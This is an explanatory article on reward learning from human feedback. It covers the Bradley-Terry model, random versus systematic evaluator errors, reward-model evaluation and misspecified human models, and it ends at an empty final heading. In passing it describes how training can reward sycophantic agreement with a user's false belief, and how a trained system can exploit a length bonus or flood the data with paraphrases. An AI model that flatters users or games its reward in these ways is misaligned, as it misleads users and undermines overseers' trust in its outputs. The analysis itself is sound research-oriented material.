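# When treating evaluators' biases as random noise is good enough, and when it fails

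## What does it mean to treat an evaluator's bias as noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for what they want but people can recognise a better attempt. An evaluator, meaning a person or an AI model standing in for one, compares pairs of outputs. A separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score any output, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

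Some of an evaluator's mistakes are random, such as slips of attention. Others lean in one direction, as when a person keeps choosing the longer of two answers. The standard method treats both kinds as random, and assumes that mistakes are more likely when the two options are close in quality. Treating a bias as noise means applying this method even when the judgements are biased.

### From comparisons to a trained system

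*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A network learned a reward function from their choices while the agent trained on the network's current predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In practice, a reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires far more scores than people can give. Here, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rest.

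With language models the procedure is much the same. A model that can already follow instructions writes two or more answers to a prompt, and an evaluator says which is better. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces where evaluators grade their preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce the grade to a win or loss before training, which discards how strongly the evaluator felt. Lambert also points out that the winner is only better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong.

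The usual assumption is that an evaluator's judgements reflect a true reward, which is the score they would show without the evaluator's errors. Nobody observes this reward directly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the final training step as maximising the average reward-model score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved, and it helps preserve what the system learned earlier.

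### The formula and its one parameter

To get from choices to scores, the method needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that the evaluator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Christiano and colleagues compare their model of an evaluator's choices to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the prediction.

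The parameter β is called the noise level or the rationality coefficient, although a higher β means less noise. When β is zero, the evaluator picks at random. When it is one, choices follow reward loosely, and when it is large, the evaluator almost never picks the worse option unless the two are nearly tied in reward.

| Reward gap in A's favour | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 62% |
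| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from evaluators' choices. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the current scores gave to the evaluator's choice, and takes the negative logarithm as the loss. The loss is about 0.1 for a choice with a predicted probability of 90%, and about 2.3 for one with 10%. The program then adjusts the scores to lower the total loss. Surprising labels therefore have a large effect on the reward model, whether they are informative or wrong.

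Choices among many options follow the same pattern, under the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. With two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The general form lets a learner draw on other behaviour too. A person who switches a robot off, for instance, has chosen "off" over letting it carry on.

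Under the formula alone, the probability of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even on an easy question. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, includes one artificial evaluator that follows the formula with β at one and another that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time but is otherwise perfect. The two learning algorithms tested often did poorly with either evaluator. Even unbiased errors can therefore impair learning when comparisons are limited.

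### Why this formula?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, base a justification on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They assume that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many distributions over choices meet that condition, so they pick one using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known and so adds no further information.

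We maximise the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to the condition on expected reward and to the probabilities summing to one. Attaching a multiplier β to the condition on reward and setting the derivative to zero gives log p(c) = β·r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. Each shortfall ε fixes one value of β. As ε goes to zero, β goes to infinity. β is zero if the person does only as well as picking blindly, and negative if they do worse. If the two options are worth 1 and 0 and the person loses 0.27 on average, they pick the better option 73% of the time, and β is about one.

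*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other ways to derive the same formula, one from an axiom about choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the other from models in which finding the best option takes energy.

The maximum-entropy argument is a good one when the analyst knows only how much reward a person loses on average. It doesn't justify ignoring a known bias. If the analyst also knows that the person chooses longer options than reward alone would explain, that adds a second condition, and the same calculation yields probabilities proportional to exp(β·r(c) + λ·length(c)), with a separate term for length. The argument also doesn't produce a single β for all questions. A person who loses 0.1 reward on average has a β of about 2.2 when two options differ by 1 in reward, and about 0.46 when they differ by 10.

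Common practice nonetheless fixes β at one for everybody and every question, usually by leaving it out. The formula that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use to train reward models has no β in it. (They do report a β of 0.05, but that is the strength of the KL penalty. The two uses of the letter are easy to confuse.)

Leaving β out doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses if every evaluator has the same β. Only the product of β and reward enters the formula, so if everyone had a β of 2, the model would learn scores twice as large and rank everything as before. If β varies, however, the model can learn distorted differences in reward. Suppose careful evaluators with a β of 3 judge all the mathematics, while careless ones with a β of 0.5 judge all the poetry. The reward model will then learn gaps in mathematics six times as wide as equally important gaps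 in poetry, and a system trained on it will have that much more to gain from mathematics. Real pools of evaluators are certainly mixed. For example, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a public set of 16,038 comparisons for testing reward models, collected from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages.

### Errors that lean

A random error is a mistake whose direction does not depend on any feature of the options. A systematic error, or bias, tends in a consistent direction and depends on some feature of the options, the prompt or the presentation. Three biases come up repeatedly in this literature.

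Anchoring is the tendency to let the first thing one sees influence later judgements too much. Suppose a homeowner asks how long a bathroom renovation takes, and the right answer is six weeks. The evaluator reads an answer that says two weeks, then one that says six, finds six excessive, and picks the two-week answer. If the evaluator had read the six-week answer first, they might have picked it instead. Lambert describes a related bias, prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on how the whole answer is judged.

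An evaluator with a length preference favors longer answers because they mistake length for thoroughness. For example, if two answers both give the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C, but one adds three paragraphs, one of which contains a false claim about altitude, this evaluator picks the longer answer.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user's stated beliefs, or flattery, at the expense of truth. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. One answer politely corrects the mistake, and the other congratulates the user on a fascinating fact. If the evaluator shares the belief or likes the warmer tone, the second answer wins and training rewards the agreement. Lambert raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating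 the two roles might reduce the problem, but it makes long conversations impractical to judge because someone has to keep the conversation going in real time.

No positive β can reproduce such choices, because the better option would always win more than half the time, and the chance of a mistake would depend only on the gap in reward. Suppose an evaluator has a β of one and a length preference that adds 2 to the appeal of the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 1, the evaluator chooses it only 27% of the time. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not help, because these errors do not cancel as random errors tend to.

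Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this objection against noise models in general, listing anchoring, framing effects and loss aversion among the systematic departures from optimal choice that such models miss. They also acknowledge that doing better is difficult. Writing known biases into the model of the evaluator leaves out the biases that nobody has identified yet. Learning the biases from data alongside the preferences faces a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified: the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly and a person who perversely works against the opposite preferences, and favouring simpler explanations does not settle which is right. This difficulty is a fair part of the case for the noise assumption, which is crude but requires very little knowledge about the evaluator.

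### Good enough for what?

Whether a reward model is adequate depends on the standard, and researchers use at least three.

The strictest standard is recovery, meaning that the learned scores match the true reward except for the zero point and the unit of measurement, which comparisons cannot determine.

A looser standard is that the reward model ranks outputs correctly. Its accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it gives the better output a higher score, and most benchmarks report some version of this. If new judgements from the same sort of evaluators determine which output counts as better, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well partly because of that bias. Frick and colleagues guard against this with a second set of test questions, in mathematics, programming and other subjects, where a program or an answer key can check correctness.

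The last standard is whether a system trained on the reward model does well by the true reward, which Frick and colleagues call the "ultimate test". The system's regret is the true reward it loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) measures regret by comparing the trained system with the best one that stays within the same KL divergence of the starting model, on a scale from zero (the best attainable result) to one (the worst).

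A reward model can rank answers very well and still fail when it is used for training. One reason is that accuracy counts all pairs equally, while training favors the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 answers perfectly except that it puts the worst one on top. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but a procedure that picks the top-scoring answer will pick the worst one every time.

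Another reason is that the test pairs may look nothing like the outputs the system produces during training, so accuracy on the test pairs does not guarantee accuracy on those outputs.

Razin and colleagues add a less obvious reason. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the system is likely to produce, training improves the system very slowly. They prove that as the variance of those scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In some of their experiments, even the true reward produced worse results than a learned substitute that spread the scores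 more widely, so recovering the true reward does not guarantee a good result within a limited amount of training either.

Experiments confirm that a reward model's ranking accuracy is a useful but imperfect guide to how well training with it will go. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped at random, then treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Accuracy correlated with success at 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several sampled answers, and at 0.64 when it was used for reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. Because the flips were random, these results show that the link between accuracy and success is loose even without bias.

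Frick and colleagues ran the test with people. They used nine well-regarded reward models to train nine copies of one language model and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine copies did no better than the untrained original. Of the measures they tried, a reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences still best predicted how well its copy did. But votes are evaluators' judgements too, so a shared taste for length or flattery would raise both the reward models' accuracy scores and the copies' vote scores.

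Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark accuracy and the results when each picked the best of 16 answers. With reinforcement learning, the correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark gave similar results, and some top scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the model being trained. The researchers concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

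Bias can create the same gap. Suppose a reward model is correct except that it adds a small bonus for each word. If the two answers in each test pair are similar in length, the model will rank them almost perfectly, even though it has not recovered the true reward. But a system trained on that reward can write answers longer than any in the test, and each extra word earns the bonus.

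## Why does random error wash out while a consistent error is learned?

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 in true reward, and β is 1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of σ(1), or about 73%, that an evaluator picks A, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The table below shows the share of labels that favour A under five kinds of evaluator, and the reward gap that a learner would infer by taking that share at face value, which is log(share / (1 − share)).

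| Evaluator | Labels favouring A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the formula | 73% | 1.00 |
| Same, but 20% of labels flip at random | 64% | 0.57 |
| Adds 1 to whichever answer comes first, in random order | 69% | 0.80 |
| Adds the same amount to both answers | 73% | 1.00 |
| Adds 0.5 per 100 words, and B is 300 words longer | 38% | −0.50 |

Only the preference for length reverses the ranking. More labels widen the difference between the two kinds of error. When 100 evaluators vote on this pair, A wins a majority more than 99% of the time if 20% of the labels flip at random, but less than 1% of the time if the evaluators share the length preference.

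### Labels that flip at random

Let p be the chance that the evaluator prefers A, and let each label flip with probability ε, whatever the pair. (This ε is a flip rate, and has nothing to do with the shortfall in reward that goes by the same letter in the maximum-entropy argument.) A label favouring A can arise because the evaluator preferred A and no flip occurred, or because the evaluator preferred B and a flip did occur. The observed share is therefore

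(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p at 73% and ε at 20%, this comes to 64%. Subtracting one half from each side gives a more useful form:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

A flip rate of ε multiplies A's lead by 1 − 2ε, so A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above one half every ranking is reversed. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is a flip rate of 5% because half of random answers are correct by chance.

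Randomly flipping labels preserves the order of the answers' scores but shrinks the gaps between them. If 20% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.57 and a true gap of 3 looks like 1.22. No gap can look larger than 1.39, because the better answer is never recorded as preferred more than 80% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs only the right order. That is true when a system keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, but less true in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps also matters.

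Flips also make data less informative. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a bound under which a learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to do as well as it would without flips, where ε is the flip rate. This is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Their work concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but their correction works for reward models too. Let L(x, y) be the ordinary loss for a label that puts x above y. They replace it with

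[(1 − ε)·L(winner, loser) − ε·L(loser, winner)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the clean label puts A above B. The learner receives that label with probability 1 − ε and the reverse with probability ε. When we average the corrected loss over these two possibilities, the L(B, A) terms cancel, leaving L(A, B) multiplied by a factor of ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals one. So on average the learner minimises the same loss as it would with clean labels. In the worked example, the learner's target probability rises from 64% back to 73%.

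Label smoothing, an older remedy, has a plus sign where this formula has a minus, and leaves out the division. It guards against overconfidence, but it moves the target from 64% to 58%, further from the truth. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two methods by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched training on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, smoothing raised the average from 0.78 to 0.87, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

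The correction requires a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues assume is known in their proofs and tune by cross-validation in practice. It also relies on the flips being random. If we apply it with ε at 20% to the evaluators who prefer length, it adjusts their 38% to 30%, as if random flips had moved the figure toward 50%. This makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

### A preference for length

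Suppose each extra word adds b to an answer's appeal. The chance of choosing A is then

σ(r(A) − r(B) + b·(length(A) − length(B)))

Regrouping the terms gives

σ([r(A) + b·length(A)] − [r(B) + b·length(B)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with "true reward plus b times length" in place of the true reward. A reward model flexible enough to represent that sum can fit the labels perfectly. In the example, the sum favours B by 0.5, so the probability that A is preferred is σ(−0.5), or about 38%.

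Random flips are the less harmful error, but they fit the formula less well than a consistent bias does. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. If 20% of judgments are flipped at random, the inferred gap is 0.57 for each step but only 0.99 for A against C, although the two steps add up to 1.14. No single set of scores reproduces all three gaps. A consistent bias doesn't leave even this small misfit, so a good fit is no evidence that the evaluators are unbiased.

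More data of the same kind makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with many labels from an AI evaluator and few from people. It splits the expected squared error of each training step into a squared bias and a variance, and extra AI labels reduce only the variance. The same arithmetic applies to A and B. With 100 comparisons, the inferred gap is −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.2. With 10,000, the gap is still −0.5, but the standard error is about 0.02. Since the true gap is 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the expected squared error by less than 2%, from 2.29 to 2.25.

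Changing β doesn't help either, because it rescales the reward and the length term together, so 200 extra words are worth one unit of reward at any β. Lowering β only changes the units here, though it is sometimes described as trusting the evaluator less.

That exchange rate also determines when the bias does visible damage. A worse answer overtakes a better one when it has more than 200 extra words for each unit of reward it lacks. With a smaller difference in length, the ranking of the pair survives and only the gap is wrong. (The figure of 0.5 per 100 words is invented for the example, though real evaluators do often favour longer answers.)

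A bias can be learned even if only some evaluators share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect when only some labels are biased. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions shift what evaluators reward. They have no direct evidence of this from preference labelling, but the algebra holds for any consistent shift. If a fraction f of labels come from biased judgements, and bias changes the chance of choosing A by δ, the overall share choosing A moves by f·δ, regardless of the number of labels. In our example δ is −35 percentage points. If half of the labels are biased, 55% favour A, and the inferred gap falls from 1 to 0.22. The ranking reverses once about 65% of the labels are biased.

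Smaller shifts can matter too, because training acts on them repeatedly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the inferred gap. For a system trained to the ideal optimum with a KL penalty of strength λ, that increase multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), which more than triples them when λ is 0.1.

### Position and generosity

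Now suppose the evaluator adds 1 to the appeal of whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, the chance of choosing it is σ(2), or 88%. When B comes first, it is σ(0), or 50%. If a coin toss decides which answer comes first in each comparison, A receives 69% of the labels.

For a true gap d and a pull c, the general expression is

½[σ(d + c) + σ(d − c)]

This equals one half when d is zero and rises with d, so the better answer still gets more than half the labels, however strong the pull. But a strong pull wastes most of the data. When c is 5, only 51% of labels favour A. On this one pair, a pull of 1 has the same effect on the totals as flipping 9% of the labels at random.

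Without randomisation, the pull toward the first answer is an ordinary bias. If a labelling tool always shows B first, A and B appear equally good, and a pull of 2 instead of 1 would put B ahead. Similarly, if the tool always puts one system's answers first, the reward model could learn to favour that system's style. A developer who has recorded the order can do better than averaging the labels. The log-odds of preferring A are 2 when A comes first and 0 when B does. Their mean, 1, is the true gap, and half their difference, also 1, is the pull.

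A reward model scores one answer at a time, with no information about where that answer appeared on the evaluator's screen. When the order is randomised, nothing in the answer's text predicts its position either, so the model can't learn the evaluator's position bias. But the text does show the answer's length, so an evaluator's preference for longer answers can become part of the score.

If a generous evaluator adds the same amount to the rewards of both answers, the comparison doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best system if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. An evaluator who is kinder to all poems than to all proofs therefore does no harm as long as each comparison is between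 two poems or two proofs. If evaluators gave marks out of ten instead, their generosity would raise the recorded scores.

### When the error rate varies

The argument about flips assumed one flip rate for every pair, but in practice some comparisons are harder than others for reasons unrelated to the reward gap. When flip rates vary, a Bradley-Terry fit can still rank answers in the wrong order, even if every rate is below one half and the better answer in each pair therefore wins most of the time.

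Suppose there is also a third answer, C, which is worse than B by 2. A is written in technical language, and 40% of labels flip whenever A is one of the two answers, while labels comparing B and C never flip. A still beats B in 55% of labels and C in 59%, and B beats C in 88%, so the majority is right for every pair. But A's average win rate against the other two is 57% and B's is 67%, so the fitted reward model ranks B first.

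The fit follows average win rates because of how it balances its errors. Let s(y) be the fitted score of answer y, and w(y, z) the share of labels that prefer y to z. Assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and let the learner give each answer any score it likes. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

Σ [σ(s(y) − s(z)) − w(y, z)] = 0

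for every y, where the sum runs over the other answers z. In words, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. The predicted average rises with the answer's score. The answer with the higher observed average must therefore receive the higher score.

Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematical identity behind this equivalence to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on paired-comparison models before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for preference learning with hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the evaluator's identity, the criteria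 they had in mind and any passing lapse of judgement.

Hidden differences between evaluators can misorder answers in the same way as uneven flips. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options. Option A is worth 10 points to 60% of evaluators and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the rest, and C is worth 2 points to everybody. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair most evaluators choose the option with the higher average. But A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so the reward model ranks B above A. These evaluators may all be right about what they themselves value, so it would be hard to call their disagreement an error. The learner still receives one pool of labels and treats the disagreement as noise.

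The resulting order also depends on which answers are in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of evaluator, in which raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% swaps the ranking of the other two. Even unlimited data would not prevent this. In the example with technical language, if A and B are equally common, B overtakes A only when C makes up more than about 14% of the sampled answers. A language model that wrote many paraphrases of C could raise its share above that threshold. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a general weakness of the method. One remedy they discuss is to give less weight to answers that are very similar to many others.

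Some of the published examples depend on very small margins. Shirali and colleagues also imagine that a third of evaluators strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. The method favours the medium summary even though its average reward is lower, but the medium summary beats either alternative only 50.3% of the time. The example with technical language has a wider margin because it assumes flip rates as far apart as 40% and zero.

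It is also a failure of the fitting method, since the labels themselves contain the right order. A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select such options as a known fault of Borda-like fitting. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, instead look for the ranking that agrees with the most labels. They prove that the share of misordered pairs goes to zero as evaluators are added, however much their error rates differ, provided each evaluator is right more often than not on each pair. Here their method would recover A, B, C. Finding the best ranking exactly is computationally intractable for large sets, so they use an approximate search. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which Halpern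 and colleagues say is common, would also rank A first if every pair had enough labels. Neither approach corrects for the length preference, because most labels on that pair are wrong.

Hidden disagreement can be harder to correct. Suppose half of evaluators value answer B at 3 more than answer A, and half value it at 1 less. In a second population, half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less. If everyone picks the answer they value more, both populations split evenly, although B has the higher average in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such comparisons. More information from each person would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that identifying hidden types of evaluator requires rankings of at least three answers, while Halpern and colleagues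 describe work in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some further conditions.

All of this assumes that the learner can adjust each answer's score freely. A real reward model computes every score from shared parameters, so adjusting one score moves others. Halpern and colleagues prove that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the standard method can rank one answer above another even when every evaluator prefers the second. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the ideal fit. The corrected loss for random flips does not require freely adjustable scores. Its average equals the clean loss for every setting of the parameters, so it brings the learner back to whatever it would have learned from clean labels, good or bad.

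### When a bias behaves like noise

In the harmless cases, after averaging over everything hidden from the reward model, the chance of choosing one answer over another is the same function of the gap in true reward for every pair. This function equals one half when the gap is zero and rises with the gap, but it need not be logistic. Whenever this holds, a better answer has a higher average win rate against any set of rivals, so the Borda order is the true order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version in which each option's perceived value differs from its average by an independent draw from the same distribution, which covers most textbook kinds of noise.

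A developer who wants to treat a known bias as noise therefore needs the following to be at least roughly true:

- **The direction of the error is unrelated to anything the reward model can detect in the answers.** Random ordering achieves this for position. Length fails, unless the answers in each comparison are equally long, in which case the bias cancels.
- **The error rate is below one half and similar across pairs.** If it is below one half but uneven, the labels still contain the right order, but a Bradley-Terry fit may not find it.
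- **Evaluators make their errors independently.** Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 evaluators who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Errors that would cancel in a large independent pool may not have cancelled yet.
- **There are enough comparisons to make up for the lost information.** At a flip rate of 45%, Chowdhury and colleagues' formula calls for about 100 times as many as with clean labels.

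## How close must the assumed evaluator be to the real one?

No real evaluator meets those conditions exactly, so a developer needs to know how far off the learned reward will be when the assumed evaluator is slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches a person act and infers the reward the person is pursuing. Comparing two answers is a simple case of the same problem, with one situation and two possible actions.

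### Two measures of the gap

Let θ be the unknown numbers that define the reward, such as the value of reaching a goal. In state s, the real person takes action a with probability π*(a | s; θ). The learner assumes a different rule, π̃(a | s; θ), usually the Boltzmann formula, and picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under it. This estimate is θ̃, and the true value is θ*.

Hong and colleagues measure the gap between the two rules in two ways, both based on KL divergence:

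worst-case gap = the maximum, over all θ and s, of KL(π*(· | s; θ) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ))

average gap = the average, over the states the person visits, of KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))

The worst-case gap is small only if the two rules nearly agree in every state and for every reward the learner considers. The average gap is measured only for the true reward, and gives more weight to states the person visits often. The discouraging theorem holds even when the worst-case gap is tiny, and the encouraging one requires only a small average gap, so each is stronger than it would be with the other measure.

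### A tiny gap and a huge error

Theorem 2 gives a discouraging result for continuous actions, such as the thrust of an engine. For any dataset, any assumed rule and any positive ε, there is a possible person whose worst-case gap from the assumed rule is below ε, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values. This person can be chosen so that every recorded action is the one they were most likely to take, so the result does not depend on the data being a fluke.

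In the paper's example, an action is a number a between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). A θ near 0 rewards low actions and a θ near 1 rewards high ones. The learner sees a single action close to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and when θ is below 0.001, the person gives a billion times too much weight to a tiny window around that action. If the window is a trillionth wide, the person chooses an action in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01, even though the estimate of θ is almost as wrong as it could be.

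Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. This person does act outside the window more than 99.9% of the time, so a few more observations would almost certainly correct the estimate. Still, the theorem rules out any guarantee that covers every conceivable person.

### When a smaller gap means a smaller error

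The encouraging result, Theorem 3, adds an assumption called strong log-concavity and concludes that

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average gap

The assumption requires that, for each action, the logarithm of its probability plotted against θ bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. The curve therefore has no second peak and no flat stretch. When c is small, many values of θ explain the action almost equally well, and the bound is weak.

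With unlimited data, the estimate θ̃ maximizes the average log-likelihood under the assumed rule. Because this function is curved, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers it by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². At θ*, the assumed rule falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the average gap, so the drop cannot exceed that gap. Rearranging gives the bound.

Log-concavity means that once a rising θ has made an action less likely, a further rise cannot make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues think many natural behaviours have this property, but they give a simple exception. In a grid of nine squares, moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 and again when it is between 6 and 10, but not in between. A learner who sees someone move up can explain it by either range, and a small change in the rule the learner assumes the person follows could switch the estimate from one range to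 the other. This can happen even though the person is acting almost optimally.

The Bradley-Terry model is log-concave in the reward gap between two answers, but its curvature falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. A positive c therefore exists only if reward gaps stay within some range. In the earlier example, evaluators choose the better answer 38% of the time because it is shorter, when the formula predicts 73%. The KL divergence is 0.27. If we know that the true gap lies between −1 and 1, the bound allows a squared error of up to 2.8. The actual squared error is 2.25, since the learner infers a gap of −0.5 instead of 1. The bound holds, but the learner still ranks the answers backwards. The theorem only limits the size of the error, and that limit shrinks as the bias does.

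### Myopia and false beliefs

To apply the bound to a particular bias, we need to know how large a gap the bias creates. Hong and colleagues treat the bias as a mistake in an otherwise sensible plan. The person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. A myopic person uses a γ that is too low. Someone with an illusion of control overestimates how predictable the effects of actions are.

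Let R be the largest possible reward and Δ the largest total difference between the believed and the real probabilities of what happens next. A false belief changes the value of one step by at most about RΔ/(1 − γ). The same mistake recurs at every later step with a further discount, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Converting differences in Q into differences in choice probabilities brings in the number of actions, N. The results are

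false beliefs: average gap ≤ 2NRΔ / (1 − γ)²

myopia: average gap ≤ 2NR·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's own. Halving the bias halves the bound, but the bounds can be far too loose to use. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, which are the values in one of the paper's own experiments, a person whose discount factor is 0.97 gets a bound of 500. A learner who expected the person to pick blindly among five actions would have a gap of at most 1.6.

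### Tests with simulated and real people

The experiments are therefore better evidence about the size of the error. In three small gridworlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of its moves went astray. The learner inferred the goal's value from simulated people who either underestimated the risk of going astray or discounted the future too steeply. In all three grids, the error in the reward rose with the average gap, and a small gap always meant a small error. The gap also predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. In one grid, the same false belief caused a larger error than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more.

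Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game where the unknown was the landing pad's position. Some of the simulated players misjudged the effect of thrust, and others were still learning the game. Theory gives some reason for caution about learners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) derives an error guarantee for a learner who follows the Boltzmann formula, but shows that none exists in general if all we know is that the learner's regret vanishes over time. Such a learner may never reveal how they rank the options they reject.

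To test this with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then had the learner assume different mixtures of a near-optimal policy and the imitation policy, ranging from all near-optimal to all imitation. The closer the assumed player was to the real one, the smaller the error in the learned reward.

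This is encouraging, but mixing moves the assumed player straight toward the real one. A developer who corrects for one bias and misses another might not move the assumed evaluator in that direction. In all of these tests, the learner also had to infer only a single number, whereas a reward model for language has to score a vast range of answers.

### What parameter distance leaves out

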